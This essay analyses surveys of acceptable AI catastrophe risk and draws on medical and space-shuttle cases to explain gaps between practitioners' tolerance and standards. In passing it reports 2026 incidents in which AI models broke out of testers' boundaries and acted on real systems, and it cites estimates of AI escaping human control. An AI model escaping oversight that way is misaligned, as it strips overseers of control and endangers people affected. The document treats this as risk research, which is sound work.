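AI companies' safety frameworks contain almost no probabilities of harm, so anyone who wants a figure for acceptable AI risk has to ask people directly. Two surveys published in 2026 did this, one of 111 people who work on American national security and the other of 933 members of the Australian public. Neither survey targeted the engineers who build AI models.

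### The Compton constant

The national security survey borrows an idea from the first atomic bomb project. In the 1940s, scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, considered whether the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The physicist Arthur Compton, who helped lead the project, later discussed this danger with the writer Pearl Buck. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) retells her account. In it, Compton had decided not to go ahead with the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe was above three in a million, and the calculated chance came out slightly lower.

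Three in a million is the risk Compton would tolerate, and "slightly lower" is an estimate of the actual risk, but little evidence supports that estimate. The scientists' own analysis argued that the chain reaction could not plausibly happen, and gave no probability. Hans Bethe, a key figure in that work, thought Compton had made the number up and that it was far too high. But Kent notes that Compton never corrected the interview, which appeared in 1959, and infers that he did see a risk of that size as about the most he could accept in wartime. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent calculates that a limit consistent with official policy on radiation would be no higher than one in a million billion a year.

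Experts can also endorse a level of risk without working out what it means. Kent describes physicists who assessed whether a particle collider at Brookhaven, an American laboratory, could destroy the Earth. They had theoretical reasons to rule the danger out, but in the first version of their paper they also wrote that upper bounds on the risk of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the remark after Kent objected.

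In AI, the name "Compton constant" now has two meanings. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, use it for the probability that a very powerful AI escapes human control, which is only an estimate. The organisers of the national security survey use it for how policymakers weigh that danger against AI's benefits, which also depends on how much risk they will accept. The historical number also differs between sources. Engels and colleagues give 3 in 100,000, ten times Kent's figure, while the Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* gives 1 in 3 million, about a ninth of Kent's.

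### Asking the same people for an estimate and a limit

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, which collected responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the 111 people who completed the survey, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years.

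One question asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Respondents chose from a list of ranges, and 26% put the chance at 10% or more. The press release, Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), adds that 40% put it at 5% or more. Another question asked for the highest risk of catastrophe that would be a fair price for society to pay for the economic and strategic gains of leading the world in AI:

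| Highest acceptable risk | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 35% |
| 1% to under 5% | About 15% |
| 5% to under 20% | 14% |
| 20% or more | 12% |
| Too uncertain to say | 24% |

*The 15% is what remains after subtracting the published shares.*

The range "below 1%" is too wide to compare with most safety standards, as is the lowest range in the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares. The higher ranges allow a rough comparison. A 1% chance by 2050 is about 1 in 2,400 a year, which is twice the frequency that HSE considers intolerable for an accident killing 50 people at one industrial site. About 41% of respondents named a limit of 1% or more for a catastrophe at least 200,000 times as deadly as such an accident. They may have had enormous benefits in mind, or they may never have converted the figure to a yearly risk. Seeing "below 1%" as the first option could also have made 1%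 seem small.

The survey's main strength is that the same people gave both an estimate of the risk and a limit, the highest risk they would accept, so the researchers could compare each person's two answers. Suppose one official estimates the risk at 10% and would accept 1%, while a colleague estimates it at 1% and would accept 10%. The first thinks the risk is ten times too high, and the second thinks it is well below the acceptable limit. But their average estimate and average limit are both 5.5%, so a reader who saw only the averages would conclude that they find the risk just acceptable. Feynman's figures for the space shuttle did not allow this comparison because they included only estimates of the risk, not limits.

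Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions:

| Estimated risk compared with own limit | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% |

In the survey's best-known result, 61% of respondents (the sum of the first two rows) put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable.

### What "at or above" hides

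The answers don't show whether the nine people in the middle row think the risk is too high, because each person's estimate and limit fall in the same range. In the 1% to 5% range, someone could estimate the risk at 1.5% and accept 4%, and so find the risk acceptable. In the range below 1%, someone could estimate 0.9% and accept only one in a million, which makes the risk 9,000 times too high for them. Among the other respondents, 25 gave estimates above their limit and 22 gave estimates below it.

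Counting ties on one side also makes it easy to get a majority. If each question had five ranges and people ticked one at random each time, their estimate would match their limit 20% of the time, exceed it 40% of the time and fall below it 40% of the time, so 60% would be "at or above". The respondents were surely not guessing, and the real ranges were not equally popular, but a result of 61% does not by itself show that these practitioners tend to find the risk unacceptable. A table of every combination of answers would be much more informative, because it would show how many people were one range over their limit and how many were several ranges over.

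Only 56 of the 111 people in the sample also answered both questions. If the other 55 had done so, the share at or above their limit could have been anywhere from 31% to 80%. Even if the 56 were a random sample of some larger group, the 95% confidence interval for that group's share would run from about 48% to 72%.

The two questions may also cover different risks. The estimate includes catastrophes caused by anyone's AI, while the limit is the risk respondents would accept for the sake of American leadership. An official might put the total risk at 10%, nearly all of it from hostile states, and accept 5% for the sake of leadership. Her estimate would be twice her limit, yet she might want the United States to move faster because she thinks that would make the country safer. Many respondents could reason like this, since 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to national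 security. Finding out would have required asking them how much risk the pursuit of leadership adds. Researchers call this added risk "marginal risk", and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that people who work on advanced AI use the idea inconsistently.

Answers elsewhere in the survey fit this explanation. When asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 32% of respondents leaned towards safety, 29% towards speed, and 38% chose "balanced". If a clear majority thought the pursuit of AI leadership carried an intolerable risk, more respondents would probably have chosen safety.

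### How the summaries changed the question

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues paraphrase the questions instead of printing them, and their paraphrases differ. The main text describes a respondent's limit as the maximum risk that society should accept, while the caption to the chart of limits describes it as the level at which pursuing AI leadership would be unacceptable. In the nine ties, the respondent's risk estimate equals the limit, so the estimated risk is acceptable under the first description but unacceptable under the second.

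Some summaries also overstate the result. The discussion of key findings says most respondents believe the risk "right now" exceeds their own limit, but the estimate was for the period up to 2050, and only 45% of the 56 gave an estimate above their limit. A heading in the appendix repeats the "most". The press release gives the 61% figure but omits that it is based on 56 people.

Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of the launch event, quotes Tkeshelashvili describing the 61% as a finding about the risk of humans losing control of AI and causing a catastrophe. That is a narrower harm than any AI-caused catastrophe, which could also come from people using AI as a weapon. The survey asked separately about AI operating outside human control within ten years, and the median answer was 33%, far above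 most respondents' estimates for a catastrophe. (The press release misreports this figure too, as the share of respondents who expected it to happen.) Comparing the stated limits with these answers, instead of with the catastrophe estimates, would put far more people over their limit.

### Who answered, and who paid

IST invited 350 people through its professional networks and through referrals from other respondents. Over 93% of respondents had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge, the results therefore describe national security specialists with an interest in AI, not the typical officer or diplomat. These specialists probably give higher estimates of risk than their colleagues would. It is harder to predict whether they would also accept more risk, because working on AI risk could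 make someone more demanding or could make a 5% chance of disaster seem ordinary.

The Future of Life Institute funded the survey and was a partner in it. It hosts a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Under IST's policy, the authors are solely responsible for the analysis. The Forecasting Research Institute advised on the questions, and the authors published the figures that undercut their headline. The funding is still a reason to rely on the tables rather than the summaries, and to ask whether people who distrust the funder were less likely to take part.

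All respondents saw the answer options in the same order. People sometimes favour options near the top of a list, but this would distort the comparison only if it affected one of the two questions more than the other. Reversing both lists for a random half of the sample would have been an easy way to test for this. Sixteen respondents answered in an interview, where they may have been less willing to admit to an extreme limit.

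The survey closed just before several incidents came to light in July and August 2026, in which AI models broke out of the boundaries their testers had set and acted on real computer systems. Tkeshelashvili expects that these incidents would have changed the answers, so repeating the survey would be a good test of the tolerance question. Such news is a reason to raise an estimate of the risk, but not obviously a reason to accept more or less of it. If respondents' limits moved as much as their estimates, the limits would look more like a general level of worry than settled preferences.

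### What Australians would give up for safety

Some researchers want the public to help decide how much AI risk is acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Members of the public bear the risk, and surveys of them can show whether a standard would have public support, but not whether practitioners accept more risk or less than the standard allows.

Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, presents results from the University of Queensland's survey of 933 Australians. The university's announcement, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), identifies it as the 2025 edition of the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence. The main results on acceptable risk are:

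- 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.
- A majority would support a delay of 50 years.
- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

The 94% figure is the least useful of these for measuring tolerance. Noetel summarises the question without quoting it, and "expect" can mean "predict" or "demand". As he describes it, the question also doesn't mention what people would have to give up for more safety. Respondents could have taken "AI" to mean a chatbot, a driverless car or a future system that outperforms every human. Mentioning aviation may have influenced the answers, because flying is famous for its safety. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of the sample about cars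 instead.

The questions about delay are better because they specify what respondents would give up to reduce the risk. If 80% would wait ten years to remove 4.5 percentage points of catastrophe risk, then those people consider the wait no worse than that much added risk, or 0.45 points per year. Their answers still don't show the maximum risk they would accept. Someone who prefers a 0.5% risk after a ten-year wait to a 5% risk now might accept 3% now, or might refuse even 0.01%. Finding the maximum would require further questions with other risk levels, as in the threshold technique. The questions also describe the tradeoff incompletely, and respondents might answer differently if they learned that other countries would not wait, or that AI might have cured a disease they have.

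The final question comes closest to measuring risk tolerance, because it sets a specific risk against a specific benefit. If half the respondents refuse a 1% risk, the median limit for that benefit is around 1%. By comparison, 46% of the American practitioners who named a limit put it below 1%. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the benefits differ and Noetel does not define the catastrophe.

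These answers also show that the 94% does not establish a limit on the risk respondents would accept. If the other half would accept a 1% risk, then at least 44% of respondents both expect aviation-level safety and would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe. They may see aviation as the standard for ordinary products and the 1% as a risk worth taking for an extraordinary reward. A company that used the 94% as evidence of how much risk the public tolerates would not be accounting for that reward.

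### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

Noetel argues that experts assess AI's risk as at least 4,000 times higher than the level Australians expect. He puts the chance of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year, and cites forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. He compares the danger to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

He seems to have reached 4,000 by comparing total deaths a year. Five airliner crashes a day, with about 330 people on each plane, would kill roughly 600,000 people a year, which is 4,000 times 150. The number is not the ratio between the risk from AI and the risk of taking a flight, although the figure of 1 in 30 million could suggest that it is.

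The comparison with flying depends on how often a person flies. A 2% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over 75 years, is about 2.7 in 10,000 a year. That is 8,000 times the yearly flight risk for someone who flies once a year, and 800 times the risk for someone who flies ten times.

Both ratios use the chance of a catastrophe as each person's chance of dying, which is correct only if the catastrophe kills everyone. If it kills a tenth of humanity, a randomly chosen person's risk is a tenth as high. The American survey defined a catastrophe as more than 10 million deaths (about one person in 800 worldwide). The table shows how many times riskier AI is than flying under each assumption about the death toll, with the chance of catastrophe fixed at 2% by 2100.

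| Deaths in the catastrophe | Compared with one flight a year | Compared with ten flights a year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8,000 times | 800 times |
| A tenth of humanity | 800 times | 80 times |
| 10 million people | 10 times | About the same |

A forecast of 12% would multiply every figure by six. Noetel is therefore right that these forecasts usually imply a danger well above that of flying, but how far above depends mainly on how many people a "catastrophe" kills. The last row doesn't show that a 2% chance of 10 million deaths is acceptable, because many regulators set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once, and a frequent flyer has chosen to fly. The aviation figure also comes from counting accidents, while the AI figure is a forecast of an event that has never happened.

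### The missing survey of AI developers

No published survey appears to have asked the people who build advanced AI for the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept. Schuett and colleagues asked experts how to set limits but not what the limits should be.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned chances of disaster of about 10% to 25% in interviews while continuing to develop AI. Their decision to continue shows that they tolerate a risk of at least 10% only if stopping would remove the risk. Suppose a chief executive thinks the chance of disaster is 20% if her company continues and 19% if it stops, because its rivals would carry on. By continuing, she accepts one extra percentage point of risk in return for the benefits she expects. If she instead thinks that stopping would raise the chance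 to 21%, because her company is more careful than its rivals, her decision to continue doesn't show that she tolerates any added risk.

*The Economics of p(doom)* also examines how much risk a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth. The result is a recommendation, and developers may accept more or less risk.

Some evidence suggests that staff at AI companies are worried. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter warning of "a real risk" that AI development could outpace people's ability to understand or control it. But the quoted warning includes no estimate of that risk and no limit on how much is acceptable, so one signatory might want to stop at a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster and another at 1 in 5.

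Surveys of expert estimates of AI risk are much more common than surveys of the risk people accept. The AI Impacts survey is the largest. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may help explain why estimates differ, but a developer who raises her estimate after learning about those concepts has not necessarily changed the risk she would accept.

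A 2026 Delphi study asked experts to estimate AI risks but did not measure how much risk they would tolerate. Researchers from the University of Queensland and MIT's FutureTech research group questioned 272 experts over three rounds. Of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts gave 18 more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if nobody acts to reduce them (University of Queensland, 2026). The study also asked for estimates assuming people took practical precautions, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents the average probabilities. Only five risks remained above 10% under that assumption.

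The fall from 18 to five shows how much the experts think precautions would help, but not whether they would accept the remaining risk. An expert who thinks precautions would cut a risk from 15% to 8% might accept 8% in return for AI's benefits, or might want a ban until the figure is below 1 in 10,000, and would give the same answers in the study either way. The experts' views on which risks deserve priority don't show this either, because people can rank dangers without finding any of them intolerable.

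The study's estimates aren't directly comparable with the limits from the American survey. The study counted either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion as catastrophic, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. An official who would accept a 5% chance of 10 million deaths by 2050 hasn't said whether they would accept a 10% chance of such an attack by 2030.

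A survey of developers could avoid these problems by asking about a decision they might actually face:

> Your company has finished a new model. It can release the model now, or spend six months on safety work that would halve the chance of a serious accident. Other companies will release similar models during those six months. What is the highest chance of the model causing at least 1,000 deaths within five years at which you would still release it now? 1 in ____

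The next question would ask the developer to estimate the same harm over the same five years, so researchers could pair the answers without using ranges. At companies that already score their models' risks, the survey could also ask the developer at what score they would stop. Stelling and colleagues point out that one company in their review already publishes such scores and could set a risk tolerance by naming the score it treats as the limit.

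A random half of the developers should read a version of the question in which every other company also waits six months. Suppose the median answer is 1 in 1,000 when rivals go ahead and 1 in 100,000 when they wait. Developers would then be accepting a hundred times more risk because of competition. A researcher who asked only about the case where rivals go ahead would mistake the effect of competition for the developers' own view of what is safe enough.

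## Explaining a gap and deciding what should change

Before deciding what to do about a gap, someone has to find out what produced it. Two developers might report the same risk tolerance in a survey, though one thinks a risky model is worth the risk and the other would release it only because rivals will. An agreement between AI companies to wait might change the second developer's decision, but not the first's. Measurement errors are the easiest explanation to check, so they come first.

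### Checking the measurement

Suppose a hospital's doctors accept a median miss rate of 0.25% where the guideline allows 1%. The gap, as a ratio, is 0.25, so the doctors look four times stricter than the guideline. But the guideline counts planned artery procedures, which the survey left out, and hospital records show that these make up half of the events. Without them, the guideline allows 0.5%, and the gap is 0.5. A split-ballot pilot shows that the word "missed" lowers answers by a factor of 1.5. A neutral question would have produced about 0.375%, which makes the gap 0.75. If the confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 1.1, it includes 1, so the doctors may not differ from the guideline.

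Because the gap is a ratio, the corrections multiply. The original factor of 4 is 2 × 1.5 × 1.33, and only the factor of 1.33 remains unexplained.

A researcher who chooses corrections after seeing the result can make almost any gap disappear. Researchers should therefore list the corrections in advance, support each with its own data, and apply those that widen the gap as well as those that narrow it. For instance, if these doctors were thinking of a percentage of heart attack patients, converting their answer to a percentage of everyone they send home would make them look even stricter.

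### Removing one pressure at a time

If a gap remains after these checks, it may come from fear of blame, costs or benefits that fall on someone else, unfamiliarity with the standard, distrust of the evidence behind it, or habit. A researcher can test for one of these causes by asking practitioners about a decision they have just made and what they would have done if that cause had been absent.

*The Association between Medicolegal and Professional Concerns and Chest Pain Admission Rates* (Brooker, Hastings and colleagues, 2015) examined whether physicians' fear of being sued was associated with admitting patients with chest pain. Over three months, an emergency department admitted 576 patients with a suspected heart problem or kept them for observation. Research assistants approached the physician during or just after the decision in 271 of these cases and collected 259 completed surveys.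 According to NEJM Clinician, the survey was anonymous and the department belonged to an academic hospital in New York City.

Physicians said they would not have admitted 30% of the patients if there had been no legal risk, or 29% if a miss rate of 1% to 2% had been accepted.

The design improves on conference surveys because the physicians answered about real patients and had no time to forget their reasons. The results also suggest that concern about lawsuits explains roughly 30% of the admissions at most, because the physicians would have admitted about 70% of the patients anyway. The near match between 30% and 29% suggests that physicians saw an accepted miss rate as legal protection. But those who answered both questions in a row may have repeated their first answer. Randomly assigning each physician only one of the two questions would settle that.

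The answers are still predictions about a hypothetical situation, and physicians may find it more comfortable to blame legal risk than to admit excess caution. As a control, the researcher could ask whether the physician would have admitted the patient if something irrelevant had been different, such as the day of the week. If 10% of decisions changed, only about 20 of the 30 percentage points would be due to legal risk. The sample also came from one department and covered fewer than half of its admissions. Even if the 259 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points.

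ACEP published such a rate three years later, but the small follow-up survey by Samuels and colleagues found no change in clinicians' answers. They note that medical findings can take up to 17 years to reach practice. A simpler explanation is that a rate published by a professional body doesn't bind a jury. *ED Protocols Might Add to Liability Exposure of Low-risk Chest Pain* describes how a patient's lawyer can turn a 3% risk into 1 in 33 and ask jurors whether they would want their mother to be that one. Few doctors would be reassured that the jury in the case it discusses could not agree and the doctor's side paid nothing.

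### Testing liability without asking doctors

Quinn, Chung and Kim (2023), in *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain*, used insurance records rather than opinions to examine about 1.16 million American emergency visits for low-risk chest pain from 2008 to 2017. Of these visits, 16.6% led to admission. When a state had one more paid malpractice claim per 100,000 residents, its admission rate was 3.66 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 22%. They used heart attacks as a control, because doctors admit those patients regardless of legal risk, and found no clear link between admissions and claims.

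An earlier study of fainting found a larger effect. *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates* (Quinn, Chung and colleagues, 2020) reported a 7-point rise in admissions of lower-risk patients for each extra claim per 100,000 people.

The heart attack control doesn't rule out another explanation for the chest pain result. Claims and admissions both fell over the decade, and the model compares each state with itself over time, adjusting for patients' age and sex but not for the year. New risk scores spread over the same period and could have reduced admissions for low-risk chest pain, without changing heart attack admissions, while claims fell for unrelated reasons. Comparing states within the same year would be a better test. For now, the two kinds of evidence support the view that liability makes doctors stricter, but the size of the effect is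 uncertain.

### Costs to others, distrust and ignorance

In the same insurance records, low-risk patients who stayed in hospital cost $20,216 on average, compared with $3,096 for those who went home. The doctor who admits the patient doesn't pay for the stay or risk catching an infection from it. To test whether doctors overlook the expense when deciding whom to admit, a researcher could tell a random half of them what the stay would cost the patient. If that half accepts more risk from discharge than the other half, the doctors' original answers were strict partly because they didn't account for costs that other people pay.

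Distrust is harder to detect, because a doctor who departs from a protocol rarely writes down why. The HEART Pathway, for example, combines the HEART score with two troponin tests three hours apart to identify patients who can go home early. In a randomised trial, physicians departed from the pathway for about 20% of the 141 patients assigned to it. According to REBEL EM's *Is it Time to Start Using the HEART Pathway*, they did more than the pathway advised for 19 of the 66 low-risk patients (29%) and less for about 13% of the high-risk ones. Extra testing and hospital care made up roughly two thirds of the departures. With perfect adherence, 46.8% of patients could have gone home early.

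Later data may partly explain the gap. *The disutility of stress testing in low-risk HEART Pathway patients* found that stress tests were uncommon in these patients and seldom revealed anything. Each extra point on the risk score roughly doubled the odds that a low-risk patient would be tested. Doctors who didn't know the pathway would probably have ordered extra tests at every score. These doctors seem to have known roughly how much risk each patient faced and to have applied a stricter threshold than the pathway does, though we can't tell from this pattern whether they doubted its evidence or feared the consequences of missing a diagnosis.

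Udo Hoffmann, a heart imaging specialist at Massachusetts General Hospital, commented in ACEP Now on a different trial of the HEART score. He wondered whether physicians would have followed the score more closely after seeing its results in their own patients. A hospital could test this by showing local results to a random half of its doctors. If only that half became less strict, distrust of outside evidence helped cause the gap.

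Distrust of a standard can also be reasonable. Hospitals that admitted a larger share of their Medicare patients had fewer heart attacks among those patients. Cotterill's *Hospitals Vary in Rates of Missed Acute Myocardial Infarction Diagnosis* reports admission rates of 38% for the lowest fifth of hospitals and 81% for the highest. A doctor who treats elderly patients therefore has some grounds for thinking that a standard based on younger patients is too loose.

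Ignorance of the standard is the easiest cause of a gap to test. The researcher asks practitioners what the standard says, shows it to those who don't know, and asks them again what level of risk they would accept. To check for anchoring, the researcher should show another group a different genuine limit, such as one from another country. If both groups move towards the number they saw, they haven't learned anything from the standard.

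### When practice is looser than the standard

Fear of lawsuits can't easily explain why practitioners would accept more risk than a standard allows. Hill, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence to Accelerated Diagnostic Protocol for Chest Pain in Five Emergency Departments*, found a large departure of this kind in and around Edmonton, Canada. The protocol required a second troponin test for patients whose first result was between 4 and 99 nanograms per litre. Physicians ordered it for only 22% of them, and the pattern was revealing:

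| First troponin result (nanograms per litre) | Patients who had the second test |
|---|---|
| 4 to 9 | 2% |
| 10 to 19 | 21% |
| 20 to 29 | 78% |

The test's upper limit of normal was 18. If physicians had been weighing a gradually rising risk, the share would probably have risen more gradually. The jump suggests they took a "normal" result as the all-clear, either from habit or because they misread the protocol, which also uses 20 as a cut-off. Ignorance of the protocol is less likely, since the hospitals had introduced it with a video, a written guide and training sessions.

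A doctor may sensibly skip the second troponin test when they know that a patient's level is always slightly raised. This probably explains few of the missed tests, because Hill and colleagues found that only 9.4% of the patients who missed the test had a recent earlier result to compare. Crowding is still a possible explanation, because patients whose care departed from the protocol left almost four hours sooner, although they were also less ill on average.

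Among patients with a single troponin result of 4 to 19, 4.5% had a major adverse cardiac event (MACE) within 30 days, compared with 1.7% of patients the protocol classed as low risk. Doctors who treated the two groups alike would therefore have been mistaken. The missing test didn't necessarily cause the difference, since the patients with a single result may have had higher troponin levels to begin with. Physicians also admitted 14% of these patients, so 4.5% is not their miss rate.

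Adherence also declined during the 19 months of the study. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed a well-known explanation for such declines from the Challenger accident and called it the "normalization of deviance". People depart from a norm, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new norm. The next departure then looks small because they compare it with the last one rather than the original rule. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she said that conduct outsiders would call deviant can come to seem acceptable to insiders.

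Feynman noticed that NASA treated each safe return with damaged O-rings as a reason to fly again. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers' repairs added to this confidence because they seemed to work. In Retro Report's film *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". The agency also waived its own requirements for the seals, according to the film. A researcher who compared practice with the rules in force in January 1986 might therefore have found no gap. To detect such drift, a study has to compare practice with the original standard as well as the current one.

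Vaughan concluded from the documents that nobody broke a rule or took a risk they understood to be deadly, according to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her 1996 book. This contradicts the popular story that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. If she is right, the engineers and managers mainly changed their estimate of the danger. They accepted more seal damage over time, but the probability of death they would have accepted may not have changed. This matters for choosing a remedy, because evidence can correct an estimate of danger.

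The Columbia accident of 2003 strengthens Vaughan's case. Foam had struck the shuttle on earlier flights. Days after the crew died, the programme manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan points out that someone in his job could have said the same about O-ring damage before 1986.

The evidence outside NASA is thinner. In *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, a hospital interviewee recalls a colleague who arrived from elsewhere, thought the checks for obtaining blood for transfusion were oddly loose, and after a while accepted them. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind* finds ignored warnings before the Chernobyl and Deepwater Horizon disasters. But investigators look for warnings after a disaster, and nobody counts the organisations that relaxed a rule and came to no harm. Practice also sometimes drifts towards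 greater strictness, as it did when British nuclear companies began treating safety objectives as requirements. A fairer test would be to ask new staff, in their first month and again a year later, to estimate a risk and say how much risk they would tolerate. If normalization occurs, their answers should move towards those of their colleagues.

### Should practitioners' tolerances shape the standard?

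The case for listening to practitioners is that they know about drawbacks a standard's writers may have missed. A committee can write "keep the patient overnight" without knowing that the ward is full or that the hospital has opened a clinic for the next morning.

The theory behind this comes from *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a 1980 report for the US nuclear regulator by Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues. They argue that people accept options, not risks, so no all-purpose number can express the risk a society accepts. The same group published a book on the subject, *Acceptable Risk*, in 1981.

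The decision-threshold formula can help explain a gap. In the earlier example, a night in hospital was worth 0.20 to a patient about to have a MACE and did 0.004 of harm to any other patient, so the doctor should send home patients with a risk of up to about 2%. If a next-morning clinic provides half of that benefit, the night in hospital adds only 0.10, and the threshold rises to 3.8%. A doctor with access to the clinic can therefore accept almost twice the guideline's risk while sharing all of its authors' values, so the right response is to add the clinic to the guideline.

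Opponents reply that the risk of death falls on other people, while the practitioner may benefit from accepting more of it. A doctor who admits fewer patients may get a quieter shift, and an engineer who approves a cheaper beam may please her client. Fischhoff proposed in 1994 that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every person exposed. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires only that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do so. Fischhoff also doubted that professionals can speak for the public, because they have too little contact with ordinary people and live too differently from them.

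People also learn little about a risk from not having had an accident. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) uses the example of overtaking a slow car. The driver learns at once whether it worked, and the result influences the next decision, but most risky overtaking works. If each shuttle flight had a 1 in 100 risk of disaster, NASA had a 79% chance of safely completing the 24 flights before the Challenger accident. A doctor who takes a shortcut with a 2% risk of harming each patient has a 36% chance of seeing no harm in 50 patients, and a higher chance if some of those harmed go to another hospital.

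Practitioners are well placed to describe the options and their drawbacks. They have no special authority to say how much danger other people should bear, and their own accident-free record does little to give them any. Fischhoff and colleagues argue that letting professionals decide, copying past practice and calculating the best choice each favour some interests, so choosing among these methods is a political decision. Replacing a standard with the median answer from a survey of practitioners would also be a political decision, even if it looked like a technical adjustment.

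One way to separate the two kinds of disagreement is to give practitioners and the people exposed to the risk the same description of the options, including the downsides that practitioners say the standard ignores. The survey in *Non-ED Providers Have Surprisingly Low Risk Tolerance* is a partial model because it asked clinicians and patients the same question. If both groups prefer the option that the standard forbids, the case for revising the standard is strong. If only practitioners prefer it, their tolerance justifies a public discussion but not relaxing the rule. Patients can also report lapses that staff have stopped noticing, as *Sailing Too Close to the Wind* proposes.

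A gap can have several causes at once, so whoever applies a remedy should measure the gap again afterwards. Choosing a remedy for liability needs particular care, because Quinn, Chung and Kim doubt that capping payouts at $1 million or $2 million deters many lawsuits, and think decision aids and guidelines probably influence doctors more.

| Cause of the gap | Evidence that points to it | Remedy |
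|---|---|---|
| Different units or a misleading question | The gap shrinks after conversion or with neutral wording | Measure again before changing anything |
| Fear of blame or lawsuits | Decisions change when legal risk is absent | Change liability, for example by protecting doctors who follow the standard |
| Costs or options that the standard leaves out | Practitioners and those exposed prefer the same option once both know the facts | Revise the standard |
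| Costs or benefits that fall on someone else | Practitioners and those exposed choose differently on the same facts | Involve those exposed in setting the limit |
| Distrust of the evidence | Answers change after practitioners see local results | Share local results, and revise the standard if they contradict it |
| Ignorance of the standard | Practitioners can't state it, and change their answers after reading it | Train |
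| Habit or normalized departures | Newcomers' answers drift towards their colleagues', or estimates fall without new evidence | Train with accident and near-miss data, and measure again regularly against the original standard |
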